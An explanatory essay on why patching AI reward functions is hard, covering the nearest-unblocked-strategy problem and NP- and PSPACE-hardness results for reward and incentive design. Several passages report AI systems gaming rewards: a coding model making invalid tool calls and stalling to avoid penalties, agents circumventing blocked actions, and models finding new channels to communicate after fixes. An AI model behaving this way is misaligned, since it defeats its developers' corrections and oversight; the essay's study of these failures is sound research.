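# What worst-case complexity results show about patching AI objectives

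## Patching an objective as a two-level problem

Reinforcement learning trains an AI agent by trial and error to raise a numerical score, which is the agent's objective. The objective rarely captures everything the designer wants, and agents regularly find behaviour that scores well but isn't what the designer intended. Researchers call this reward hacking. Designers often respond with a patch: they add a penalty, bonus or constraint aimed at the unwanted behaviour, then train or run the agent again. Whether the result is better depends on which behaviour now scores highest, so the designer has to take that into account when choosing a patch. Computer scientists have proved that several formal versions of this problem are computationally hard in the worst case, but these results don't show that patching cannot work.

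### The nearest unblocked strategy

Suppose programmers give an AI the goal of producing human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it grows more capable, its highest-scoring plan becomes giving people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points whenever the AI administers heroin. The highest-scoring plan is now to administer cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official list, and the best plan becomes inventing a drug that is not on it. They then penalise forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug, but the AI can still use a separate machine to do it. The next plans are to pay humans to do it and to run an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use.

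This account comes from Arbital's encyclopedia page *Nearest unblocked strategy*, which named the problem and is commonly attributed to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. An agent maximising an objective U settles on a behaviour X that the designer dislikes, so the designer adds a penalty P that covers X. The agent's new best response (the behaviour that scores highest under the patched objective) may look fine for a while, but once the agent's range of options widens, it is likely to be very close to X, changed just enough to fall outside P. This is because a near-copy of X shares most of what made X score well.

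Arbital lists three preconditions. First, the agent must search for whatever satisfies some criterion, so that blocking one answer leads it to another with the same merits. Second, the domain must be too rich for the designer to list every neighbour of the blocked behaviour. Noughts and crosses fails this test, because anyone can check all nine squares and see that no other square works almost like the centre. Third, the designer must lack an exact specification of what is valuable. Chess is complicated, but a chess program has a complete definition of winning, so its programmers do not have to forbid bad moves one at a time.

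A commenter named Paul, replying on the same page, accepted most of this but doubted its relevance. He thought a system that maximises some quantity minus a list of ad hoc penalties is so plainly doomed that sensible people will not build one, and that the problem counts against that whole approach to design. Someone replied that the disagreement was about whether advanced agents will ultimately maximise anything over a rich space of options.

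Language models already show something like this pattern. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a model inside simulated rule systems, many of them reconstructed from real regulations with known loopholes. After each round of training, an automated generator wrote a patch for every successful exploit, and any later plan that violated a patch received no reward. They ran this process for 100 rounds in five of the systems. Scores peaked early, but new loopholes kept accumulating, and later plans often kept the old mechanism while complying with the wording of the patches. In a separate test, they multiplied the existing penalties in the scoring rules by as much as twenty, which delayed the first successful exploit but had little effect on how many the model eventually found. Because the generator reacted to exploits after the fact, and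 many of its patches addressed a plan's wording but not its mechanism, the experiment is good evidence about patches chosen without anticipating the model's next move, but weaker evidence about patches in general.

Evidence from industry is less controlled. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a coding model deployed by Cursor. Training originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command), so the model learned to avoid negative reward by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor then began counting those calls as failures. The model also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, and Cursor changed the reward again. Jackson and colleagues do not link the second exploit to the first fix, so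 the case shows repeated patching but not clearly displacement.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review by Rogero (2026) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes two closer matches. After developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, agents tried other commands to get round the block. OpenAI closed the flaws that its models had been using to pass messages through an internual software system, and within days the models found a new way to communicate through the same system. Both fixes restricted access and left the reward unchanged, but the agents responded as in the two-level problem, by looking for another way to do what the fix had blocked.

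### The design problem as a formula

The hardness theorems usually model the agent's world precisely as a Markov decision process. For a robot vacuum cleaner, a *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot is, which rooms are dirty and how much charge remains. The *actions* are what the robot can do in that state, such as move, clean or dock. *Transitions* give the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the present state and the action taken, not on earlier history. The *reward* is a number assigned to each pair of state and action. A *policy* specifies one action for every state. Its score is the total reward it collects on average, either over a fixed number of steps or over an endless run in which later rewards count for less.

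Policies multiply fast. With four actions in each of twenty states there are 4²⁰ of them, about 1.1 trillion. For a fixed reward this is no great obstacle, since standard algorithms find a best policy without trying them all. The designer's task is different, because the reward is the thing she gets to change:

$$\max_{x \in X} \; D(y) \quad \text{where} \quad y \in \arg\max_{y' \in Y} \; \big[ A(y') + x(y') \big]$$

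Here X is the set of patches the designer may use, and Y is the set of policies open to the agent. A(y′) is the score of policy y′ under the original objective, x(y′) is the amount the patch adds to or subtracts from that score, and D(y) is the value of policy y to the designer. "Arg max" means whichever policy attains the maximum. The designer, who can influence y only through x, chooses the permitted patch that makes D(y) as high as possible, where y is the policy that scores highest for the agent once the patch is in place. The problem is called bilevel because the agent's optimisation sits inside the designer's.

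Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, study a version in which the patch consists of bonuses and the designer, whom they call the principal, has a fixed budget to spread over pairs of state and action. One of their examples is small enough to solve by hand. An agent chooses among routes through a little network, and three of the routes matter:

| Route | Agent's score | Designer's value |
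|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 2 |
| Second | 7 | 3.5 |
| Third | 6 | 5 |

Without a patch, the agent takes the first route. The designer prefers the third, but getting the agent to take it would require a bonus of at least 2, and her budget is 1. Her best patch puts the whole budget on a step that belongs only to the second route. This raises the agent's total for that route to 8 and the designer's value from 2 to 3.5. A bonus of 0.99 would not have raised her value at all.

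The patched agent is now indifferent between two routes, and the answer depends on how it breaks the tie. Ben-Porat and colleagues assume that it breaks ties in the designer's favour. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, assume the opposite, which is the more natural assumption for anyone worried about safety. Their designer has a list of admissible policies, meaning roughly those that avoid forbidden actions in the states they actually reach. In its simplest form her problem is

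$$\min_{R} \; \lVert \bar{R} - R \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{OPT}^{\epsilon}(R) \subseteq \Pi^{\mathrm{adm}}$$

The problem is to find the reward function R closest to the original one, R̄, such that every policy scoring within a small margin ε of the best under R is admissible. In the route example, the designer's bonus of 1 would fail this requirement, because it leaves the routes tied and the agent might stay on the first one. Closeness is measured by straight-line distance, so raising a reward counts the same as lowering one by the same amount, and the patch can mix bonuses with penalties. The full version also favours patches that lead the agent to perform well under the original reward.

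### P, NP and harder problems

Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. A *problem* here is a family of questions, and an *instance* is one fully specified member of that family, such as a particular environment with a particular reward function and budget.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm always decides in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. For example, navigation software can quickly decide whether a driving route of under 30 kilometres connects two addresses. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have evidence that is quick to check. One such problem is whether a courier can visit all of today's addresses in a round trip of under 200 kilometres. Given such a trip, anyone can confirm it by adding up the distances.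 Finding one may be much harder, and if none exists, there may be no short proof of that.

Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same or, as *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) informally puts it, whether "everything efficiently verifiable is efficiently computable". Most specialists expect the answer to be no, but nobody has proved it, even after AI-generated proofs settled many related questions in late 2026. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) wrote on 25 November that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was near.

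A *reduction* translates one problem into another so that a solution to the second yields a solution to the first. Suppose two heirs want to split some heirlooms into shares of equal value. If they had a method for picking items whose values add up to any given target, they could set the target at half the total. The direction of a reduction is easy to get backwards. Here, equal division reduces to hitting a target, so hitting a target is at least as hard as equal division.

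A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. Finding the courier's shortest round trip is a standard example. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. We can prove that a new problem is NP-hard by reducing a known NP-hard problem to it, and the theorems about reward design are proved this way.

NP-hardness does not imply that a problem takes exponential time. For years many researchers assumed the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP. It holds that 3-SAT, a central NP-hard problem about satisfying logical formulas, requires time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm that beats every such exponential bound but is still far slower than polynomial. The blog post *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book that is a sequel*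 (2026) lists the hypothesis as defunct. The refutation does not settle P versus NP or change which problems are NP-hard.

The class Σ₂ᵖ (read "sigma-two-p") sits above NP and holds questions of the form "is there an x such that for every y a checkable condition holds?" An example is whether one collector at a sale with fixed prices can spend her budget so that a second collector, whatever he then buys with his own, never ends up with a collection worth more than £10,000. Her shopping list alone does not prove that she can, because someone must still check that no list he could write would take him over that limit. Whether a designer can find a patch under which every best response is acceptable is a question of the same form, although some questions of that form are easier than they look.

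Each of these results is about all instances of a problem taken together. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm correctly solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, but any particular instance may still be solved. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of places is NP-hard, yet Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a large instance that was solved. Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003. Fourteen months later, after computation equivalent to about 85 years on a single machine, researchers had proved that no shorter trip existed.

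### The argument in numbered form

We can now use these terms to state the full case against patching. The wording is a reconstruction, not a quotation from any one author.

1. Patching an objective is a bilevel design problem: the designer has to choose the patch by its effect on the agent's best response.
2. Bilevel design is NP-hard.
3. What is NP-hard cannot be done reliably.
4. Therefore patching cannot be relied on.

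Each premise is open to some doubt. The first equates an engineering practice with a formula that assumes a known environment, a fixed set of policies, an agent that finds the maximum, and a designer who can write down her own values as D. In the heroin story, the programmers could not write down D, and the AI's options grew after every patch. A designer might also settle for an acceptable patch where the formula requires the best one, or test a patch and observe the result instead of calculating the agent's response beforehand.

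Proofs support the second premise, including those by Ben-Porat and colleagues and by Banihashem and colleagues, but each covers one exactly defined version of the problem. It is uncertain whether the results apply more broadly, for instance to an objective that is itself a neural network trained on human judgements.

The third premise assumes P ≠ NP, and it depends on what "reliably" means. The theorems concern finding exact answers, or answers within a stated factor of the best, on every possible instance in polynomial time. A designer may mean something weaker, such as a decent answer on the cases she meets. The conclusion follows only if "reliably" in the third line and "relied on" in the fourth have the same meaning. The agent also has to find its best response, and the four lines don't specify how hard that is compared with the designer's problem.

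## The hardness theorems for reward and penalty design

The second premise of the argument against patching is that bilevel design is NP-hard. Four papers prove results of this kind for agents in Markov decision processes, each with different assumptions about what the designer may change and how the agent responds. A small change in these assumptions can make a hard problem easy.

### Bonuses under a budget

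In the model of Ben-Porat and colleagues, an agent plans over a fixed number of steps and a designer has a budget for bonuses. The bonuses cannot be negative, so she cannot penalise bad behaviour. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that finding the bonuses that maximise the designer's value is NP-hard, even though she knows the environment, the agent's rewards and her own rewards exactly.

The proof is a reduction from Knapsack, a standard NP-hard problem. Each item has a weight and a value and can't be split. The goal is to choose the items with the highest total value that fit within a bag's weight limit.

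To see how bonuses can encode this, suppose a robot vacuum cleaner starts each run in one of three rooms, chosen at random. In each room it can clean carelessly or carefully, and it prefers to be careless:

| Room | Robot's preference for careless cleaning | Value to the designer of careful cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 6 | 7 |
| Hall | 5 | 5 |
| Bedroom | 5 | 5 |

The designer has a budget of 10. To make the robot clean a room carefully, she must offer a bonus at least as large as its preference for carelessness in that room. Anything above that amount is wasted. Every bonus she offers counts against the budget, even though the robot visits only one room per run and can collect at most one bonus.

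A natural rule is to start with the room that gives the most value per unit of budget. That is the study, where 6 units buy a value of 7. She then has 4 units left, which is too little for either of the other rooms, so she ends up with 7. If she ignores the study and spends 5 on the hall and 5 on the bedroom, she gets 10. (Her average value per run is a third of these totals, because each room comes up a third of the time.)

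With three rooms, the designer can check all eight combinations by hand, but with sixty there are more than a billion billion. Ben-Porat and colleagues turn any Knapsack problem into a world of this kind, with a room for each item. The item's weight becomes the strength of the agent's preference for the bad action, its value becomes the designer's gain from the good action, and the bag's capacity becomes the budget. A set of items fits in the bag exactly when the bonuses needed to fix the matching rooms stay within the budget. A fast method for choosing bonuses would therefore also solve Knapsack quickly.

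Ben-Porat and colleagues also prove NP-hardness for worlds without randomness, so the hardness does not depend on the random choice of room. In these worlds a policy amounts to a path, and a budget of B lets the designer induce exactly those paths whose score for the agent is within B of the highest score it can get. This is why, in the earlier example with three routes, a budget of 1 was enough for the second route but not for the third. In a large network, the designer has to find the path that is best for her among all those she can induce. This is the same problem as finding the cheapest road route that takes no more than an hour, which is NP-hard when each stretch of road has its own toll and travel time.

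The basic hardness result predates this paper. Zhang and Parkes studied the same model in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (2008), part of a line of work on environment design, in which one party changes another's surroundings or incentives to influence its decisions. They proved the problem NP-hard by a reduction from Knapsack, as Savas, Gupta and Topcu note in *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* (2020).

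These proofs depend heavily on the budget. With 16 units, the robot's designer could fix all three rooms and wouldn't have to choose among them. A budget makes sense for the cases Ben-Porat and colleagues have in mind, such as a navigation app that gives drivers coupons for taking less-used roads. But an AI system's reward is a number in a program, and the designer can increase it without spending anything. The theorem is relevant to patching only if she has some other reason to keep the total small, such as a worry that large bonuses will distort the agent's behaviour elsewhere.

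### The smallest change that rules out forbidden actions

Banihashem and colleagues study a problem closer to patching. Their designer wants the smallest change to an existing reward function such that every policy within ε of optimal is admissible, meaning it takes no forbidden action. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to individual entries, so raising four entries by 1 and lowering one entry by 2 both have size 2.

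A designer who has found an admissible policy can easily write a patch that works. She can give the same large reward to every action the policy takes in the states it visits, and set all other rewards to zero. But this discards the original objective, and the difficulty is in finding a patch that changes it only slightly.

Banihashem and colleagues prove that even a rough answer is hard to get. Write |S| for the number of states and |A| for the number of actions. For any constant p between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish instances in which the cheapest working patch costs at most some amount ξ from instances in which it costs more than

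$$\xi \cdot \sqrt{(|S| \cdot |A|)^{1-p}}$$

This remains true for any fixed positive margin ε and any fixed discount factor (the rate at which later rewards lose value).

The square root is an approximation factor. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm always found a patch costing at most this factor times the minimum. The designer could run it on an instance of either kind and check the cost of the result. A cost of at most ξ times the factor would mean that a patch costing ξ or less exists, and a higher cost would mean that none does. She would have solved an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP.

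The proof, in the paper's appendix, is a reduction from Exact-3-Set-Cover. In this problem, there are 3k workers and a list of possible three-person teams, and the question is whether some k of the teams include everyone exactly once. For example, with six workers (k = 2) and the teams {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, we can choose the first and the last. If {2, 5, 6} replaces {4, 5, 6}, every pair of teams leaves somebody out.

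Banihashem and colleagues build an environment from such a list of three-worker teams. Most runs begin in a state that represents one of the workers. There the agent can take a forbidden action or a permitted action for any team that includes the worker, which leads to a state representing that team. The permitted action must beat the forbidden one by a certain margin, and under the original rewards it falls just short. If the designer raises the reward at a team's state by 1, she makes up the shortfall for all three members.

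To prevent the designer from simply raising the reward for every team, the construction includes an extra state where a forbidden action takes the agent to a team chosen at random. Raising any team's reward also makes this action more attractive. Banihashem and colleagues set the numbers so that she can raise the team rewards by a total of about k before the forbidden action comes too close in value to the best available action. She can therefore raise k teams by 1 each. If those teams cover all the workers, she has a working patch with a Euclidean size of √k, or about 1.41 in the example with six workers.

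If no exact cover exists, the designer has to change rewards somewhere else, either for a worker whose teams' rewards she has not raised or around the extra state. One such change might be very small, so Banihashem and colleagues add many copies of the worker states and the extra state, all connected to the same team states. Raising a team's reward still helps in every copy, but the designer has to make any other change separately in each one. With enough copies, the total change exceeds √k times the approximation factor.

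The extra state is also a small formal model of the nearest unblocked strategy. A bonus that steers the agent away from one forbidden action can make another forbidden action worth taking, so the designer has to consider both when choosing the patch.

For an environment with 10,000 state-action pairs and p = 0.5, the factor is √(10,000^0.5) = √100 = 10. The theorem allows any p between 0 and 1, and for the same 10,000 pairs the formula gives about 63 when p is 0.1 and about 1.6 when p is 0.9. With p fixed at 0.5, the factor rises to about 32 for a million pairs and 100 for a hundred million. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can stay within this factor on every instance as environments get larger. The theorem sets no limit for any single size, so it does not show that a designer with 10,000 pairs must accept a patch ten times worse than the best one. Each size has a fixed number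 of policies to check. That number may be far too large to be practical, but the theorem does not address this.

The environments in the proof are also enormous. In the example with six workers and three teams, a discount factor of 0.9 and p = 0.5, the formula in the appendix requires about 3.3 billion copies of each worker's state. Even the smallest case, with three workers and one team, requires more than two million copies, so at p = 0.5 the construction never produces an environment as small as 10,000 pairs. Banihashem and colleagues had no reason to keep these numbers down, and a more efficient proof might need far fewer copies. Still, nobody can use the formula to work out how hard it will be to patch a particular system.

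In the worst case, the problem is no easier if the designer chooses one admissible policy and has to make it outperform, by at least ε, every policy that behaves differently. Banihashem and colleagues prove hardness for this variant with the same approximation factor by multiplying the rewards in their construction by a constant. The proof relies on the cover being exact. Each worker then belongs to only one of the raised teams, so each worker's state has a single best action, and the larger rewards increase that action's advantage to more than ε. The problem is much easier if the designer is given the target policy in advance.

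The theorem also assumes that the designer wants a small change. This is reasonable, because an objective that already works well in most situations is worth preserving. But straight-line distance is a crude measure of how disruptive a patch is, because it treats a change to a reward the agent collects constantly the same as a change to one it almost never collects. The full version of the problem, which also counts performance under the original reward, is at least as hard, because the simple version is the special case in which performance has no weight.

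### When the designer does not know what the agent wants

So far the designer has known the agent's original reward function. Savas and colleagues drop this assumption. One of their examples is an online shop that wants a customer to buy several products and can offer discounts along the way. The shop knows the few types a customer can be and what each type likes, but not which type this customer is.

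At each step t, the agent is in a state sₜ and chooses an action aₜ by the rule

$$a_t \in \arg\max_{a} \; \big[ R_\theta(s_t, a) + \delta_t(I_t, a) \big]$$

Here R_θ is the reward function of the agent's true type θ, and δₜ(Iₜ, a) is the incentive the designer offers for action a. Iₜ stands for everything she has observed so far, so she can adapt her offers as the agent's choices reveal its type. Incentives cannot be negative, and she pays the incentive for an action only if the agent takes it. She has no budget limit. She wants to get the agent to a target state with the highest possible probability, whatever its type, while keeping the expected payment as low as possible for the type that costs her most. If the agent is indifferent between actions, she has to assume it will choose the one that is worse for her.

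As with forbidden actions, a solution is easy to find if there is no limit on cost. The designer picks a route to the target and offers enough at every step to persuade the most reluctant type. This usually overpays, because the type that is most reluctant at one step may be quite willing at the next. Savas and colleagues prove that deciding whether the designer can keep the cost below a given limit is PSPACE-hard.

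PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP and Σ₂ᵖ. A typical PSPACE problem is to decide whether there is a value of x₁ such that, for every value of x₂, there is a value of x₃, and so on, that makes a logical formula true. Problems in Σ₂ᵖ switch from "there is" to "for every" only once, but here the number of switches grows with the formula. Solving such a problem is like working out whether the first player can force a win in a game with many moves.

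The reduction turns this question into a problem about incentives. The formula consists of clauses that must all hold, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". Savas and colleagues represent each clause as a possible type of agent. The agent passes through the variables in order. The designer's incentives set the odd-numbered variables, and chance sets the even-numbered ones. The agent moves onto a safe track to the target once a variable gets a value that makes its clause true. If its clause never comes true, it misses the target, and bribing it onto the safe track would cost more than the limit allows. The designer has to get every type to the target with certainty, so her incentives must make all the clauses true whatever values chance assigns. She can do this only if the answer to the original question is yes.

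Much of this depends on her freedom to react to what has happened. If she has to fix the incentive for each state and action in advance, the problem becomes NP-complete. It is NP-hard, and it is in NP because anyone can check a proposed set of incentives by working out what each type would do and how much the incentives would cost.

The proof for fixed incentives uses a version of the courier's problem. A designer wants to bring a driver to a final city. The driver will travel between the other cities for a payment equal to the distance. It will make the last leg at that rate from only one city, which depends on its type, and from anywhere else it demands more than the designer's whole limit. The designer doesn't know the type, so she has to lead the driver through all the other cities, with an offer for the last leg open in each. In the worst case, the driver accepts only in the last of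 these, and she pays for a route through every city. To keep her costs below the limit, she has to find a short enough route. The environment is deterministic, so the difficulty comes entirely from not knowing the driver's type.

Savas and colleagues also consider a designer who can offer an incentive for only one action in each state. This version is NP-complete even if the agent's preferences are the same in every state. The designer is like a shop that can discount one product a week for ten weeks, when each type of customer wants only certain products. To be sure of selling something whatever the customer's type, the shop needs a set of at most ten products that includes at least one each type wants. Choosing that set is the set cover problem, another standard NP-complete problem.

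The agent in all these proofs is myopic. Under the rule above, it compares only the immediate reward and incentive for each action. Savas and colleagues chose this model to keep the notation simple, and they show that the designer's problem is no easier when the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead. The problem is PSPACE-hard even though a myopic agent can find its best response by comparing a few numbers in each state.

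The versions with fixed incentives are probably more relevant to ordinary patches, because designers usually set an objective before a round of training and revise it afterwards rather than changing it at every step. The assumption that the agent's motives are unknown suits a trained system that may have picked up goals its designers cannot see, but not a system that simply maximises the reward function they write. When the agent's motives are known and there is no budget limit, Savas and colleagues' problem can be solved in polynomial time.

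### Rewards that can take only a few values

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask the more basic question of whether any reward function captures the behaviour a designer says she wants. In their problem, she has no original objective to preserve, and changes are not penalised.

In one version, the designer lists comparisons that each require one policy to score lower than another, then looks for a reward function that satisfies them all. If the rewards can be any real numbers, she can solve this in polynomial time with linear programming, a standard method for choosing numbers that satisfy a set of linear conditions. Abel and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard if the reward can take only finitely many values. Their formal statement uses rewards that depend only on the state the agent moves into.

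A pass-or-fail test is a reward of this restricted kind. Suppose three policies lead to three different final states, and the designer wants to rank the policies first, second and third. Rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 would produce this ranking, but if the only rewards are pass and fail, two of the policies must tie. In a larger environment, where policies share some states but not others, it can be hard to tell whether any assignment of passes and fails would produce the desired ranking. Linear programming doesn't resolve this, because rounding its solution to the nearest permitted values can reverse some of the comparisons.

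Some lists of comparisons cannot be satisfied by any numbers. Abel and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions, in which the designer wants the agent to take a different action in each state but doesn't mind which action goes with which state. Let b₁ and b₂ be what actions 1 and 2 contribute to the agent's score in the second state. If the agent takes action 1 in the first state, she needs b₂ to be greater than b₁. If it takes action 2 there, she needs b₁ to be greater than b₂. No reward function that depends only on the present state and action can meet both conditions. This is a limit on what such rewards can express, and more computing power would not help.

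The NP-hardness result comes from a different obstacle, the limited choice of values. Although computers store numbers with finite precision, they can represent the solutions that linear programming finds if they use enough digits. The restriction matters mainly when the list of values is short and fixed in advance, as with pass-or-fail tests or five-point ratings. Even then, the theorem concerns a designer who wants to get a whole set of comparisons exactly right, while someone patching an objective may only need the top-ranked policy to be acceptable.

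The four models differ both in what the designer can change and in what she is trying to achieve:

| Source | What the designer controls | How the agent behaves | What she wants | What the theorem establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Porat and colleagues | Bonuses on state-action pairs, with a total budget | Maximises its total reward over a fixed number of steps; ties go in her favour | The highest value for herself | NP-hard, even when nothing happens by chance |
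| Banihashem and colleagues | Every entry in the reward function, up or down | May choose any policy within ε of the best | The smallest change that rules out forbidden actions | NP-hard even to approximate within √((\|S\|\|A\|)^(1−p)), for any constant p between 0 and 1 |
| Savas and colleagues | Incentives for actions, with no budget | Maximises its immediate reward; its type is unknown | The lowest worst-case payment that brings every type to the target | PSPACE-hard if incentives can adapt; NP-complete if they are fixed in advance |
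| Abel and colleagues | The whole reward function, with finitely many permitted values | Its score for each policy is the discounted total reward | A reward function that satisfies a list of comparisons between policies | NP-hard |

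## What makes these problems hard, and which cases are easy

The hardness theorems combine several assumptions. The patch has to be small, the designer may not know the agent's objective, and a reward in one state can influence choices in many others. If we drop these assumptions one at a time, many of the problems become easy.

### A patch that works and the cheapest patch

Banihashem and colleagues proved that the smallest working patch is hard to find, but they also describe an efficient way to find a patch that works. The designer removes the forbidden actions and computes the best remaining policy under the original reward function, which standard planning algorithms do quickly. She then changes the rewards so that this policy scores at least ε higher than every policy that behaves differently.

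The last step is manageable because the target is fixed. A policy's score is a weighted sum of rewards, with weights that depend on how often the policy visits each state. Requiring one policy to beat another by ε is therefore a linear condition on the rewards, so any mixture of two patches that satisfy it also satisfies it. Earlier research solved this problem for environments where every policy visits every state. For other environments, Banihashem and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds an approximate solution with a guarantee.

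The problem is hard because there are many acceptable policies. Suppose a forbidden route scores 8 and two permitted routes score 7 each. A bonus of 1.5 on either permitted route works. But if the designer averages the two patches and puts 0.75 on each route, both reach only 7.75 and the agent still takes the forbidden route. The working patches form separate regions, and the designer has to find which region contains the smallest patch. With two permitted actions in each of twenty states, there are more than a million policies she could try to make score highest.

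How much might she overpay by always choosing the best permitted policy? Let Δ be the difference between the highest score any policy can get under the original rewards and the highest score a permitted policy can get. Scores here are averages per step, with later steps counting for less. Let Φ be the size of the patch plus λ times the performance lost, where λ is the weight she gives to performance. Banihashem and colleagues prove that

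$$\Big(\lambda + \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\Big)\,\Delta \;\le\; \Phi \;\le\; \Big(\lambda + \frac{1}{\mu_{\min}}\Big)\,\Delta + \frac{\epsilon}{\mu_{\min}}\sqrt{|S|\cdot|A|}$$

Here γ is the discount factor, and μ_min is the smallest share of time that any policy spends in a state it visits. Both limits apply to the lowest Φ she could achieve by making a single permitted policy win, and to the Φ she gets by choosing the best permitted policy.

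The range can be wide. With 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01, μ_min = 0.01, Δ = 0.5 and λ = 0 (meaning she cares only about the size of the patch), the lower limit is 0.025 and the upper limit is 60. The theorem guarantees a working patch no larger than 60 but doesn't rule out one 2,400 times smaller. Rarely visited states raise the upper limit, because changing a reward affects a policy's score only in proportion to how often the agent collects that reward.

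In simulations, too, getting the agent to follow the best permitted policy sometimes took a larger change to the rewards than was worthwhile. One small test environment had three goals worth 50, 10 and 5, and the action leading to the first was forbidden. Banihashem and colleagues measured each patch by its size minus the agent's score under the original rewards, so lower was better. Steering the agent to the best permitted policy gave 14.96, while steering it to the goal worth 5 gave 3.82 because the patch was much smaller. In another environment, where the agent had to keep away from a cliff edge, the best permitted policy gave 1.59 and their search found nothing better.

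The problem in Ben-Porat and colleagues' model also becomes easy without a budget limit. The designer can work out the policy she would choose if she controlled the agent herself, then offer bonuses large enough to make the agent follow it. In both models, then, the hard part is keeping the cost of the patch low. A designer who only wants to stop certain known actions can find a patch in polynomial time, provided that she has an exact model of the environment and the agent maximises its reward.

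### What a budget means when nobody pays

The budget is money for Ben-Porat and colleagues, and also when one company buys work from another's AI system. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026), for example, derives payment contracts that meet their incentive conditions with the smallest possible budget. But a developer who trains her own model, as Cursor did, can change its rewards without paying anything.

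*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats reward design as mechanism design (the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested participants) with a single agent. A payment corresponds to an extra term in the reward, "a scalar the designer may add". The paper infers that every known limit on what rules can achieve is also a limit on reward engineering. That inference is reasonable for limits on which behaviours incentives can produce. But limits that exist only because the payer has finite means don't carry over unless adding reward also uses up some limited resource of the designer's.

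Banihashem and colleagues measure a change by the straight-line distance between the new rewards and the original ones, rather than by how much money it costs. They take this measure from research on reward poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with an agent's rewards to impose a policy. An attacker wants a small change because it is harder to detect. A developer who edits her own reward function doesn't need to avoid detection, but she may want a small change for another reason, such as keeping the agent's good behaviour intact.

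Distance is a poor guide to that. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell identified a kind of reward change, called potential-based shaping, that never alters which policy is best. It adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, where Φ now stands for any function that assigns a number to each state. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the designer sets Φ to 1,000 for the kitchen and 0 everywhere else. A cleaning robot gains 900 when it enters the kitchen and loses 1,000 when it leaves. If it leaves one step later, the loss is discounted to 900 and the two cancel. The distance from the original rewards is more than 1,000, but the robot's best policy is the same as before.

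A tiny change can do much more damage. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus given at every step can make an agent prefer longer runs or put off finishing. Suppose the robot gets 5 for finishing a job that takes 20 steps, and each run lasts at most 100 steps. The designer adds 0.1 for every step spent cleaning. If the bonus applies to 25 state-action pairs, the distance from the original rewards is only 0.5. Yet finishing promptly earns 7, while stretching the job to the last step earns 15.

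The designer could instead judge a patch only by how much performance it sacrifices on the original task. In the model of Banihashem and colleagues, this makes the problem easy. The best choice is the permitted policy with the highest original score, and she can make the patch as large as needed for that policy to score highest under the new objective. The NP-hardness result therefore matters only if she also wants to keep the patch small.

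A designer sometimes has good reason to change an objective as little as possible. The objective may combine many terms whose weights took months to tune, and a very large penalty on one behaviour could outweigh the rest during training. A real agent also doesn't find the exact optimum, so a change that would be harmless with a perfect planner may still affect what the agent learns. The designer may also be unsure which parts of the old objective were useful. In these cases, though, she wants to avoid particular kinds of damage, and no theorem shows that it is hard to find a patch that keeps such damage acceptably low. The reason for keeping the change small is weakest when the unwanted behaviour is easy to isolate, as Cursor's invalid tool calls were, because the designer can then penalise it heavily without affecting much else.

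### Knowing what to forbid

The designer's task also gets easier when she knows more about the agent. The incentive problem of Savas and colleagues is easy if she knows the agent's type, or if one type is *dominant*, meaning that it always demands a larger incentive than any other. In their example of an online shop, the dominant type would be a customer who needs a bigger discount than everyone else on every product. The shop can use linear programming to plan for that customer alone, since any offer that persuades him will persuade the others too. The hard cases are those where different customers need the biggest discount on different products.

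All these methods need an input that a designer often doesn't have. Savas and colleagues assume she can name the states she wants the agent to reach. Banihashem and colleagues assume a list of forbidden actions or a complete target policy. But the nearest unblocked strategy problem arises because nobody thought to list the next bad action.

Suppose the programmers in the heroin story use the efficient method and forbid only "administer heroin." The best remaining policy is to administer cocaine, so the method adjusts the rewards until the AI reliably does that. The cost of the patch may even look low, because cocaine produces almost as much measured happiness as heroin. This makes Δ small, which lowers both limits on the cost.

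More computing power would not help the programmers, because the algorithm has correctly solved the problem they gave it. An exact solution to the NP-hard version could have the same flaw, since the optimal patch that rules out heroin might still lead to cocaine. Missing information also helps explain why loopholes kept appearing in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

A designer could list what is permitted instead of what is forbidden. This is safer, but it also rules out good solutions she didn't think of, and finding them is a large part of the reason for training an agent. A complete target policy is the extreme case. If she already knew the right action in every state, she could often program the agent to take it without using a reward.

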